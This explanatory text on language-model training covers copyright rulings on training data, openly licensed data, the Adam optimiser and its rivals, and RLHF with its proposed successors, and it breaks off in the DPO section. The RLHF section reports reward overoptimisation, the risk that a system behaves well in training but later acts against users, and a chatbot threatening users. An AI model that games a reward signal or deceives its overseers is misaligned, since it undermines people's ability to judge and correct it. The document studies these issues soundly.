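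The ruling against fair use concerned Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to train a competing search tool. The other two concerned language models and books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that the company had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries and kept them, and he held that this was not fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown harm to the market for their books. *Training on Trial* (2026) points out that the judges disagreed on two matters. Chhabria did not treat the pirated origin of Meta's copies as decisive. He also took seriously the idea of "market dilution", in which large numbers of machine-written books reduce sales of human-written ones, even without copying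 them.

Anthropic settled a lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion in September 2025, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement covered the pirated copies and left other courts to decide whether training was legal.

*World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, showed that the Ross ruling was still under appeal in February 2026 and that German courts were split. One held that a model contained the song lyrics it could reproduce, while another allowed the non-profit LAION to compile a training dataset under a data-mining exception. *AI Training and Fair Use*, by the law firm Knobbe Martens, describes the answer emerging from US courts as "generally favorable to AI developers but with important caveats". In late 2026, an American developer therefore has more reason to worry about how it obtained a book than about training on it, though a ruling that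 accepted the market dilution argument would change that.

### Openly licensed text

Developers could also use text that is out of copyright or that its owners let anyone copy. By 2016, a research group had published tools for finding such pages in Common Crawl. Google's researchers knew of this work but did not test it. They gave its restriction to Creative Commons pages as one of their reasons for building a new collection, C4.

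Colin Raffel, who led the work on C4, later helped lead the test that Google had skipped, published as *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025). The team gathered eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books and computer code. For web pages, they adapted the 2016 tools to search 52 Common Crawl snapshots for licence notices, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a notice on a page may apply only to one photograph. They rejected several existing collections in which people had attached open licences to work they did not own.

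They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma and compared them with models of similar size trained on as many tokens of mostly unlicensed text. The table shows average scores on all eleven tests and on the nine that do not involve writing code. It also includes Qwen3, a much more heavily trained model, for comparison.

| Model | Training tokens | All eleven tests | Without coding tests |
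|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Comma roughly matches its rivals, but its lead over both Llama models comes from the coding tests. Open-source programmers have always licensed their work freely, so code is one of the few kinds of text the Common Pile has plenty of. The rivals also date from 2023 and early 2024, and data filtering had improved by the time Comma was trained.

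In a smaller but fairer comparison, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on the Comma text averaged 40.8 per cent, and the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web crawl, averaged 43.7. The two models scored about the same on tests of academic knowledge. On HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the FineWeb model scored 48.2 and the Comma model 39.9. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that openly licensed text has too little about hobbies, sport and daily life, which people mostly write about on ordinary web pages without choosing a licence.

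The supply of openly licensed text is the harder problem. After filtering, the Common Pile contains about 460 billion tokens. Comma's shorter training run already used many sources six times, and its longer run used some up to 16 times. To train on as many tokens as Qwen3 did, a developer would have to go through the whole collection about 78 times. Other open collections could help, such as *Common Corpus* (2025), which draws on many languages besides English. The supply is also growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. But nobody has shown that openly licensed text is enough to train a model like today's leading ones.

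An open licence is also weaker than consent. Most of these writers chose their licences before they could have foreseen chatbots, and many licences require attribution, which a model's answers do not include.

### Synthetic text and paid licences

Developers can also have one model write text for another. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite pages from C4 in other styles, such as an encyclopedia article or a series of questions and answers. They then trained new models on a mixture of the original and rewritten pages. These models were more than 2 percentage points more accurate across 13 question-answering tasks than models trained only on C4 with the same amount of computation. They learned about three times as fast, not counting the computation spent on rewriting.

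Microsoft trained its phi-4 model mostly on synthetic text in 2024, but kept web pages in the mixture because models trained only on synthetic text did worse on tests of factual knowledge.

Synthetic text still depends on scraping because the models that write it were trained on web text. Maini and colleagues also gave their model web pages to rewrite. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic text out of the Common Pile because it is unsettled whether text can be openly licensed if the model that wrote it was trained on unlicensed work.

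Paid licences have the least public evidence. OpenAI has signed agreements with publishers including the Associated Press and News Corp since 2023, but no company seems to have published a study comparing a model trained only on licensed text with one trained on scraped text using the same amount of computation. Cost is one likely reason. GPT-3's two book collections came to 67 billion tokens, or about 670,000 books at 100,000 tokens each. At $3,000 a book, the rate in the Anthropic settlement, they would cost about $2 billion. That rate compensated authors for piracy, so a negotiated licence might be much cheaper. But under Alsup's ruling a developer can buy one printed copy of each book and scan it, which leaves little reason to pay for a licence.

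In experiments, well-filtered scraped text has beaten the free alternatives that researchers have tried. No one has built a planned collection like the Brown Corpus on the scale of a modern web crawl, so these experiments cannot show how a model would do if it were trained on text that people had chosen or written for the purpose.

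## The Adam optimiser and its default settings

An *optimiser* is the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the model's parameters. The simplest one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies each gradient by a fixed number, the *learning rate*, and subtracts the result from the parameters. It is "stochastic" because each gradient comes from a small random *batch* of examples. Most users add *momentum*, which replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones, so that random fluctuations partly cancel.

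The learning rate is hard to choose because gradients vary widely in size. If one parameter has a gradient of 0.02 and another has 200, a learning rate of 0.001 changes the first by 0.00002 and the second by 0.2, so the first will hardly learn and the second may overshoot. Since 2014, most developers have avoided this problem by using Adam.

### Adam's update, step by step

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined two earlier methods that give each parameter its own step size. For every parameter, the software keeps two running averages, m and v, which both start at zero. At step t, with gradient g and the recommended settings, it does the following:

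1. It updates the average gradient: m = 0.9 × (old m) + 0.1 × g.
2. It updates the average squared gradient: v = 0.999 × (old v) + 0.001 × g².
3. It corrects both for having started at zero: m̂ = m / (1 − 0.9ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − 0.999ᵗ).
4. It subtracts 0.001 × m̂ / (√v̂ + 10⁻⁸) from the parameter.

Adam's first average, with decay rate β₁ = 0.9, covers roughly the last ten gradients and gives the direction of the step. The second, with decay rate β₂ = 0.999, covers roughly the last thousand and measures how large the gradients usually are. The constant ε = 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero.

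The table works through the first step for the two gradients above.

| Gradient | m | v | m̂ | √v̂ | Adam's step | SGD's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0000004 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| 200 | 20 | 40 | 200 | 200 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

The gradient's size cancels out in Adam's first update, so the first step is 0.001 unless the gradient is nearly zero. Without the correction for starting the running averages at zero, that step would be 3.2 times as large. Later steps stay near 0.001 while successive gradients are similar, and shrink when they differ. If a gradient keeps flipping between 1 and −1, its running average, m, settles at about 0.05 in size and the steps fall to about 0.00005.

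Adam often works without tuning because its user only has to decide how far a parameter may reasonably move in one step, while a user of SGD has to know how large the gradients will be. Kingma and Ba thought people could often guess the right order of magnitude for that step in advance.

### The values nobody types

Kingma and Ba described 0.001, 0.9, 0.999 and 10⁻⁸ as "good default settings for the tested machine learning problems". Those problems included recognising handwritten digits and classifying film reviews, with networks that were tiny by today's standards. When they compared Adam with other optimisers, they searched a dense grid of settings and reported the best results, so the charts that established Adam's reputation do not show how well the defaults perform. Nothing in the paper suggests that Kingma and Ba expected to replace the defaults, but they recommended them only for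 the problems they had tested.

Later writers dropped the limit. *Deep Learning Estimation of Absorbed Dose for Nuclear Medicine Diagnostics* (2018) credits Kingma and Ba with recommending "robust default values that perform well across a wide range of problems". Tutorials also spread the method. Machine Learning Mastery's *Adam optimization algorithm for deep learning* repeats the view of a popular 2016 review that Adam "might be the best overall choice".

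PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, uses Kingma and Ba's settings for Adam unless the programmer specifies others, so people can use Adam without seeing the numbers. Rival methods have customary settings too, and these can distort a comparison. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* that a 2024 study of why Adam beats SGD used Adam's default decay rates and the customary momentum of 0.9 for SGD, although later work suggests that SGD needs a much higher momentum.

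There is a good case for keeping Adam's default settings when nobody has time to tune them. *Towards Robust Training in NNGPT AutoML Pipeline* (2026) compared six optimisers in an automated system that trains many different networks with fixed settings, and found Adam and its variant AdamW the safest choices.

Developers of large language models, by contrast, usually train with Adam but choose their own settings. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) lists the published settings of prominent models. β₂ is usually 0.95, which averages over about 20 steps instead of the default 1,000. GPT-3's learning rate peaked at 0.00006, about a seventeenth of the default. For most of the models, developers also raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training and lowered it afterwards.

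Careless choices can be expensive at this scale. In 2020 OpenAI advised developers with more computing power to use most of it for larger models, an example the optimisation researcher Francesco Orabona gives in his lecture slides, *Understanding Adam and AdamW through Proximal Updates, Scale-Freeness, and Relaxed Smoothness*. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues traced this advice partly to the use of one learning-rate schedule for every model, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

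### Two objections and a correction

In 2017 Wilson and colleagues questioned how well Adam's solutions work on new data. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* constructs a simple classification problem on which SGD makes no errors on new examples, while Adam can do almost as badly as guessing. Adam also did worse than SGD on new data in their tests of real networks, even when it had fitted the training data better. The objection is weaker for language models that are trained on most of their text only once, because they have little opportunity to memorise it.

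A year later, Reddi and colleagues found a flaw in Kingma and Ba's proof that Adam converges, or eventually settles on the best answer, for a certain class of problems. *Breaking ADAM*, a tutorial for the PyTorch add-on torchbearer, reproduces their counterexample, which has a single parameter, x, that must stay between −1 and 1. The loss is 1010x once every 101 steps and −10x on the other 100. The losses over a full cycle add up to 10x, so the best value of x is −1.

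SGD moves x towards −1, because one gradient of 1,010 outweighs a hundred of −10. Adam divides each gradient by the typical size of recent ones. The rare large gradient raises that figure to its peak as it arrives, so it is divided by the most. With β₂ at 0.99 and no momentum, the rare gradient moves x down by about 8 times the learning rate, while the other hundred together move it up by about 10 times. So x drifts to 1, the worst possible value. At the default β₂ of 0.999, the figures are 9.8 down and 9.9 up, so x still moves in the wrong direction, but far more slowly.

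For any fixed settings, Reddi and colleagues could construct a problem on which Adam fails to converge. Developers instead choose settings for a problem they already have, and *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), a thesis, gives a guarantee that Adam converges if the settings suit the problem. But the theory is still unsettled. Dereich and colleagues proved that when the task is just to find the average of data that take two values, Adam converges to the right answer only if both values are equally likely. Larger batches and a β₂ closer to 1 reduce the error. SGD doesn't have this problem, but few people train a network to find an exact minimum, and these results did little to reduce Adam's popularity.

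AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter published in 2019, corrected a more practical fault. Developers often add a penalty to the loss to keep parameters small. With SGD, the penalty shrinks every parameter by the same fraction at each step. With Adam, the penalty becomes part of the gradient, and the software divides it by √v̂ along with everything else. If two parameters have the same value but typical gradients of 0.01 and 1, Adam shrinks the first about 100 times as fast as the second. AdamW leaves the penalty out of both averages and shrinks the parameters in a separate operation:

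new w = w − learning rate × (λw + m̂ / (√v̂ + ε))

Here w is the parameter and λ sets how strongly it is shrunk. The change took little work, and AdamW became the standard optimiser for training language models.

### Fifteen optimisers and 50,000 runs

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of successors to Adam, usually with charts that showed the new method ahead. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2021) compared fifteen optimisers on eight problems, with four amounts of tuning and four ways of varying the learning rate. Schneider estimates that the 1,920 combinations took roughly 50,000 training runs. The best optimiser depended on the problem, but Adam was a strong contender and the newer methods did not consistently beat it. Trying several optimisers at their default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them. This result supports using default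 settings in general more than it supports using Adam's in particular.

The charts may have looked so favourable because researchers tuned their own method but not Adam. One example is LAMB, an optimiser for very large batches. Its inventors reported that it beat Adam at training BERT with batches of 16,384 examples or more. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) tuned Adam's learning rate, both decay rates and other settings. At a batch size of 32,768, Adam then reached a lower loss than LAMB, 1.277 against 1.342.

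### Did network designs adapt to Adam?

Even an otherwise fair comparison of optimisers may favour Adam through the choice of network. Orabona presented this idea as a conjecture in a December 2020 blog post titled "Neural Networks (Maybe) Evolved to Make ADAM the Best Optimizer". Researchers who invent a network design usually train it with Adam first. If it trains badly, they drop it, although it might have done well with another optimiser. After some years, as Orabona puts it in his slides, "we only keep using neural network architectures where Adam works". Adam would then win later comparisons partly because researchers had kept the networks that suited it.

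If he is right, Adam's advantage should be smaller on designs that people developed with other optimisers. Results for vision networks fit this prediction. In *Unveiling the Backbone-Optimizer Coupling Bias in Visual Representation Learning* (2024), ResNet-50, a 2015 design whose inventors used SGD, scored 78.8 per cent when trained with SGD with momentum and 78.2 with Adam. DeiT-S, a newer design based on the Transformer, scored 75.4 with SGD with momentum and 78.4 with Adam.

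Zhang and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They changed ResNet-50 step by step towards ConvNeXt, a 2022 design that borrows from Transformers, and tuned both optimisers at each step. The table shows the loss after one pass through the ImageNet-21K training images. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Network | Adam's loss | SGD's loss | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
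| ResNet-50 | 6.13 | 5.34 | SGD, by 13.0% |
| With a different normalisation layer | 7.73 | 7.16 | SGD, by 7.3% |
| With a smoother activation function | 6.28 | 6.31 | Adam, by 0.5% |
| With a separate filter for each channel | 6.07 | 6.79 | Adam, by 11.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 5.96 | 6.88 | Adam, by 15.5% |

Three changes to the network reversed the result. Between the first row and the last, Adam's loss improved only slightly while SGD's became much worse. The oldest design with the oldest optimiser had the lowest loss in the table. These are training losses after a single pass, so they do not show which network would recognise new pictures best after a full training run. The experiment also does not show why the newer features spread. Researchers may have adopted them for reasons unrelated to Adam, and the features may suit it only by coincidence.

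The evidence from language and speech is less favourable to the conjecture. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Adam did better than SGD at speech recognition with LSTMs, a kind of network that dates from 1997 and so cannot have been selected for Adam. When they replaced the attention layers of a small GPT-style model with an older convolutional design, SGD's loss went from 8 per cent above Adam's to 10 per cent above it. One proposed explanation for Adam's advantage is that text contains many rare words, which SGD learns slowly. This cannot be the full explanation, because Adam also did better on human DNA, which had a vocabulary of only five symbols that were nearly equally common.

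Zhang and colleagues also found that, in nearly all the cases they tested, the advantage moved from SGD to Adam as batches grew. Developers use large batches to keep many chips busy at once, so hardware may have favoured Adam whatever networks they chose. Adam was also less sensitive to the exact settings, a practical advantage in itself.

To test the conjecture properly, researchers would run several searches for new network designs from the same starting point, with equal budgets but a different optimiser in each. They would then train every winning design with every optimiser. If each optimiser did best on the designs found with it, selection would probably explain Adam's success. If Adam did best on all of them, it would be the better optimiser.

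### Muon and the tuned baseline

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, has become the first serious rival to AdamW for training large language models. Adam adjusts each parameter separately, but most parameters in a network belong to rectangular grids, or matrices, and Muon adjusts a whole matrix at once. Suppose a layer has four parameters with these average gradients:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
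|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 |

On its first step, Adam would change all four parameters by the same amount, so the layer would learn nothing about how its two rows should differ. Muon *orthogonalises* the matrix, keeping its independent directions but making them equally strong. Here the result is 1 in the top left and bottom right and 0 elsewhere, so the two rows change differently. A few matrix multiplications approximate this result well.

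Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 used a variant of Muon in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues list a 2026 DeepSeek report among the large-scale projects that have used other variants. In Dereich and colleagues' list, last revised in June 2026, every developer that disclosed its optimiser had used Adam, AdamW or a form of Muon, though several had disclosed nothing. Developers who use Muon still train some parameters with AdamW, such as those that do not form matrices. Muon now has successors too, and *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cites AdaMuon, NorMuon, Mousse, MuonEq and Muown.

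The size of Muon's advantage is less clear. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that new optimisers were still beating a badly tuned AdamW. Many papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3's recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, a gain as large as those reported for most of the new optimisers.

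Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and measured how many tokens each optimiser needed to reach the same loss. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for the largest models the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. The fastest methods, including Muon, worked on whole matrices, which can increase the computation for each step by up to 10 per cent. That could cancel most of the gain at 1.2 billion parameters.

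They also found that copying settings from one optimiser to another is unfair even when the two are similar. The best weight decay strength, λ in AdamW's formula, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion. Stopping early could also mislead, because the optimisers' ranking sometimes changed as the learning rate fell towards the end of training.

A parallel benchmark by Semenov and colleagues found that two refinements of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, since Semenov's most carefully tuned experiments used much smaller batches. Commercial developers use large batches, which suit Muon, and their models are hundreds of times larger than any in Wen and colleagues' study. Muon's shrinking advantage is a reason to doubt claims of doubled speed, but it cannot show that Moonshot and DeepSeek were wrong to choose it.

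Pretraining loss may not be the right measure for comparing optimisers. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (November 2026) pretrained models of 60 million parameters on 2.4 to 38.4 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on mathematics questions. Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models struck a better balance between learning the new material and retaining the old. Larger models reached that point with less data. These models are far too small to show whether the same is true of commercial ones, but if it is, a developer who chose Muon for its lower loss could end up with a worse model after fine-tuning.

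## Human preference comparisons as a training signal

An optimiser such as Adam can only lower a loss that someone has written as a formula. Writing one is easy for next-token prediction, because the text already contains the right answers. Nobody has a formula that separates a good reply to a ferry passenger from a bad one, although the ferry company's staff could tell them apart in seconds. Since 2017, developers have trained models for such goals by showing people two or more outputs, asking which is best, and training on their choices.

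### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to turn preference comparisons into scores comes from taste tests. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for experiments whose results no instrument can measure. Bradley (1982) explains in *Paired Comparisons* that people judge tastes more easily with only a few samples at a time, partly because their senses tire.

The model gives each item a score, s, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

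P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Two items with equal scores each win half the time. A wins 73 per cent of the time if its score is 1 higher than B's, and 88 per cent of the time if it is 2 higher.

Bradley's worked example is a taste test of four versions of one product. The statistician looks for the scores that make the tasters' recorded choices most probable. Since only the differences between scores matter, we can set version 1 at 0, and the other three then score 1.57, 0.75 and 0.28.

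| Comparison | Tasters' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 over 1 | 112 of 140 (80%) | 83% |
| Version 2 over 3 | 46 of 63 (73%) | 69% |
| Version 2 over 4 | 47 of 58 (81%) | 78% |
| Version 3 over 1 | 39 of 54 (72%) | 68% |
| Version 4 over 1 | 34 of 57 (60%) | 57% |
| Version 3 over 4 | none | 62% |

Nobody compared versions 3 and 4, but the model still predicts the result, because tasters had compared both with versions 1 and 2.

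The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each item has one score for all judges. That assumption failed in a small example in Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. When fitted to each judge separately, the model predicts that the first would choose diet 1 over diet 2 about 10 per cent of the time and the second 64 per cent. When fitted to both together, it predicts 37 per cent, which matches neither judge. Bradley used the example to show how to test for such disagreement.

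Other models were available, including one based on the bell curve that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Its results are usually almost the same as those of the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the Bradley-Terry formula to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo and collects more than a dozen ways to derive it. The 2023 paper opens with Hamilton recalling that somebody at a conference asked why he had chosen Bradley-Terry over Thurstone's model, and he gave "a vague response involving analytic niceness and simplicity".

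### A backflip from 900 comparisons

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error to earn a high *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. The right formula for a robot that scrambles eggs is unclear, and a crude one may reward behaviour that nobody wants. People could demonstrate some tasks for the program to imitate, but they cannot easily show it how to move a body unlike their own. They could also grade everything the program does, but it may need thousands of hours of practice.

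Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, reduced the human work by training a second network to predict people's judgements. This network, now called a *reward model*, then supplied the rewards as the program practised. To train it, the researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. A contractor took three to five seconds to pick the better clip, call them equal or say that they could not be compared. The reward model assigned a reward to each moment of a clip, and the researchers used the sum as the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

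The best-known result in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. On a set of standard simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons, mostly made by contractors, nearly matched training with the real reward. Training on Atari games used 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed.

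Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because people's comparisons were more consistent than their scores. They also tested whether comparisons trained the reward model better than scores did, using the task's true reward in place of human judges. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, whose rewards varied widely in size. Neither method was consistently better on the Atari games, so the general case for comparisons rested largely on the researchers' experience with their judges.

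People also had to keep judging throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. The labour was still cheap enough to be practical. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons for one Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

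### How RLHF trains a language model

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) applies the same idea to text. In the version that OpenAI had settled on by 2022, the ferry company's developers would proceed as follows:

1. Staff write good replies to some passengers' e-mails, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained model on them.
2. That model writes several replies to each of a new set of e-mails, and staff rank them.
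3. The developers train a reward model on the rankings. It is a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single score, r, instead of a probability for every token.
4. The language model writes replies to more e-mails, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

The loss in step 3 is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the choice a person made:

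loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + e^(r_rejected − r_preferred)) ]

Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to the reply that staff preferred and 1.5 to the one they rejected. The formula then gives their choice a probability of 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. If training reverses the two scores, the probability rises to 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. The trained reward model can score replies that nobody has compared.

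Step 4 needs a safeguard, because the reward model is only reliable for text similar to what people judged. The software therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R = r − β × ln(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, p_start is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a reply scores 2.0, and its probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.1. The natural logarithm of that hundredfold increase is about 4.6. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46, and the reward is 2.0 − 0.46 = 1.54.

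*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that a model trained to write cheerful text without the penalty produced strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". It also describes a bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The model kept writing fluent English, but training now pushed it toward the lowest ratings. Because the instructions had told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

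### From cheerful stories to InstructGPT

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on human preferences. For each passage, a worker picked the best of four continuations. People preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original 88 per cent of the time for cheerful continuations and 86 per cent of the time for vivid descriptions.

Training worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model copied whole sentences from the text 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news articles. Workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but they liked the article's first three sentences even better. The researchers suspected that workers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Two of the researchers agreed on the best of four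 options only about 60 per cent of the time, and two workers agreed less than half the time.

An earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information than a comparison. But two careful workers often used the scale differently, and ratings drifted as the model improved. If most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks by always giving one of those scores. The project switched to comparisons partly because they made workers easier to supervise.

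Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put much more effort into the judging. They trained the workers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. When choosing between two summaries, workers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent). The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using these comparisons to the original posters' own summaries 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries.

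Longer summaries explained some of the gain. A more serious limitation is that the team could not afford to collect an equal amount of good human-written summaries for the rival model to imitate, so the experiment does not show that comparisons were the best use of the workers' time. When the team optimised summaries for ROUGE, an automatic score that does for summaries roughly what BLEU does for translations, quality stopped improving sooner and at a lower level than with the reward model. But if the team relaxed the penalty far enough, people liked the summaries optimised for the reward model less and less while the predicted reward kept rising.

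InstructGPT extended the method to the requests that customers typed into OpenAI's models, such as writing a story or brainstorming ideas. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine replies at a time. Ranking four replies gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so this was a quick way to collect data. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. If every pair had one better reply and all contractors were equally good at spotting it, that rate would mean each was right about 84 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement was probably a difference in taste, but to save money, the researchers had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

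The contractors preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They did so even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good replies, and a separate group of contractors who had not supplied training data had similar preferences. But InstructGPT had also learned from replies the contractors wrote, so comparisons alone don't explain the improvement. Ouyang and colleagues found that training on the written replies improved on GPT-3, and that adding comparisons improved the model again. The second stage used extra human data, so this test doesn't show what the same effort would have achieved if the contractors had written more replies instead.

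### How provisional it was

Christiano (2023), the main inventor of RLHF, explains in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* why he worked on the method. He had expected simple versions of it to run into trouble, and possibly to fail altogether, because people would find it hard to judge the consequences of an advanced system's actions, and a system might behave well in training but later act against its users. He was more interested in methods that might overcome these problems. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little reason to care what would go wrong with it. He built RLHF to show that the basic approach worked and to get people working on its faults. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post on the method's weaknesses, later quoted his remark that RLHF was one of the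 "basic solutions" that had to come before work on harder problems.

The researcher's recollection that he saw the method as a placeholder could be mistaken, but statements from the time mostly support it. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues called their work a step towards more ambitious methods, which they named. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as "a first step" and RLHF as a building block for the same methods. The 2017 paper, however, discusses making human feedback affordable and does not present the method as a placeholder.

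The researchers also acknowledged the limits of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues thought it might be better to ask people what was wrong with a summary, since two people who disagree about its worst fault may still accept each other's criticisms. Stiennon and colleagues suggested having people correct the model's output or explain their choices. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way of providing an alignment signal" (*alignment* means getting an AI system to do what people intend). RLHF fits the definition of a stopgap unusually well because its developers described possible replacements in their own papers.

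### The intended successors

If a model drafted the ferry company's timetable for a whole year, a manager comparing two drafts could not check either and might pick the one with the neater layout. In 2018, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published three proposals for such cases. All three still rely on human judgement but give the judge help from other models.

In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which one won. For example, if one model defends a ferry timetable, the other might point out that two ferries are due at the same berth at 9.10 on 14 March, which the manager judging the debate can check in a minute.

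In *amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines their answers. Developers train the next model to produce the combined answer directly. The person then repeats the process with the new model on harder questions. *Recursive reward modelling* uses RLHF at every level. Developers might first train one model to find berth clashes and another to check crew hours, then let the manager use both when comparing timetables.

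None of the three had become a routine part of training by early 2023. The first amplification experiments used small artificial problems. As evidence for debate, Ziegler and colleagues cited a 2019 experiment in which models quoted passages from a text to support rival answers, which improved question answering. Dividing a task into parts got furthest in 2021, when OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarise whole books. The models summarised short sections and then summarised the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the book.

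Christiano had planned to get RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and to have a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. He later judged both timelines too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he admitted that he had also expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

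### Why products came first

RLHF worked on the models that OpenAI already had, and it solved a problem that customers had already noticed. GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out, because it had learned to predict web pages. Ouyang and colleagues reported that fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more work on alignment was a better investment than a larger model. The methods meant to succeed RLHF were for tasks that people could not judge unaided, and few customers were waiting for such methods.

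People disagree about how much RLHF contributed to the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it had drawn about $10 billion of investment into AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved greatly. He thought that the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that imitating good conversations would have worked almost as well. The commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had been threatening its users, but the claim that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF was a guess. Neither side had results from the controlled comparison that Stiennon and colleagues had been unable to afford.

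### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF is awkward to run because the developer has to train a reward model, keep generating new replies and balance the reward against the penalty. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

It relies on a formula that Ziegler and colleagues had used in 2019. For a given reward r and penalty strength β, the best possible model gives each reply this probability:

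p_new = p_start × e^(r/β) / Z

Z is a number that makes the probabilities of all replies to the same e-mail add up to 1. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

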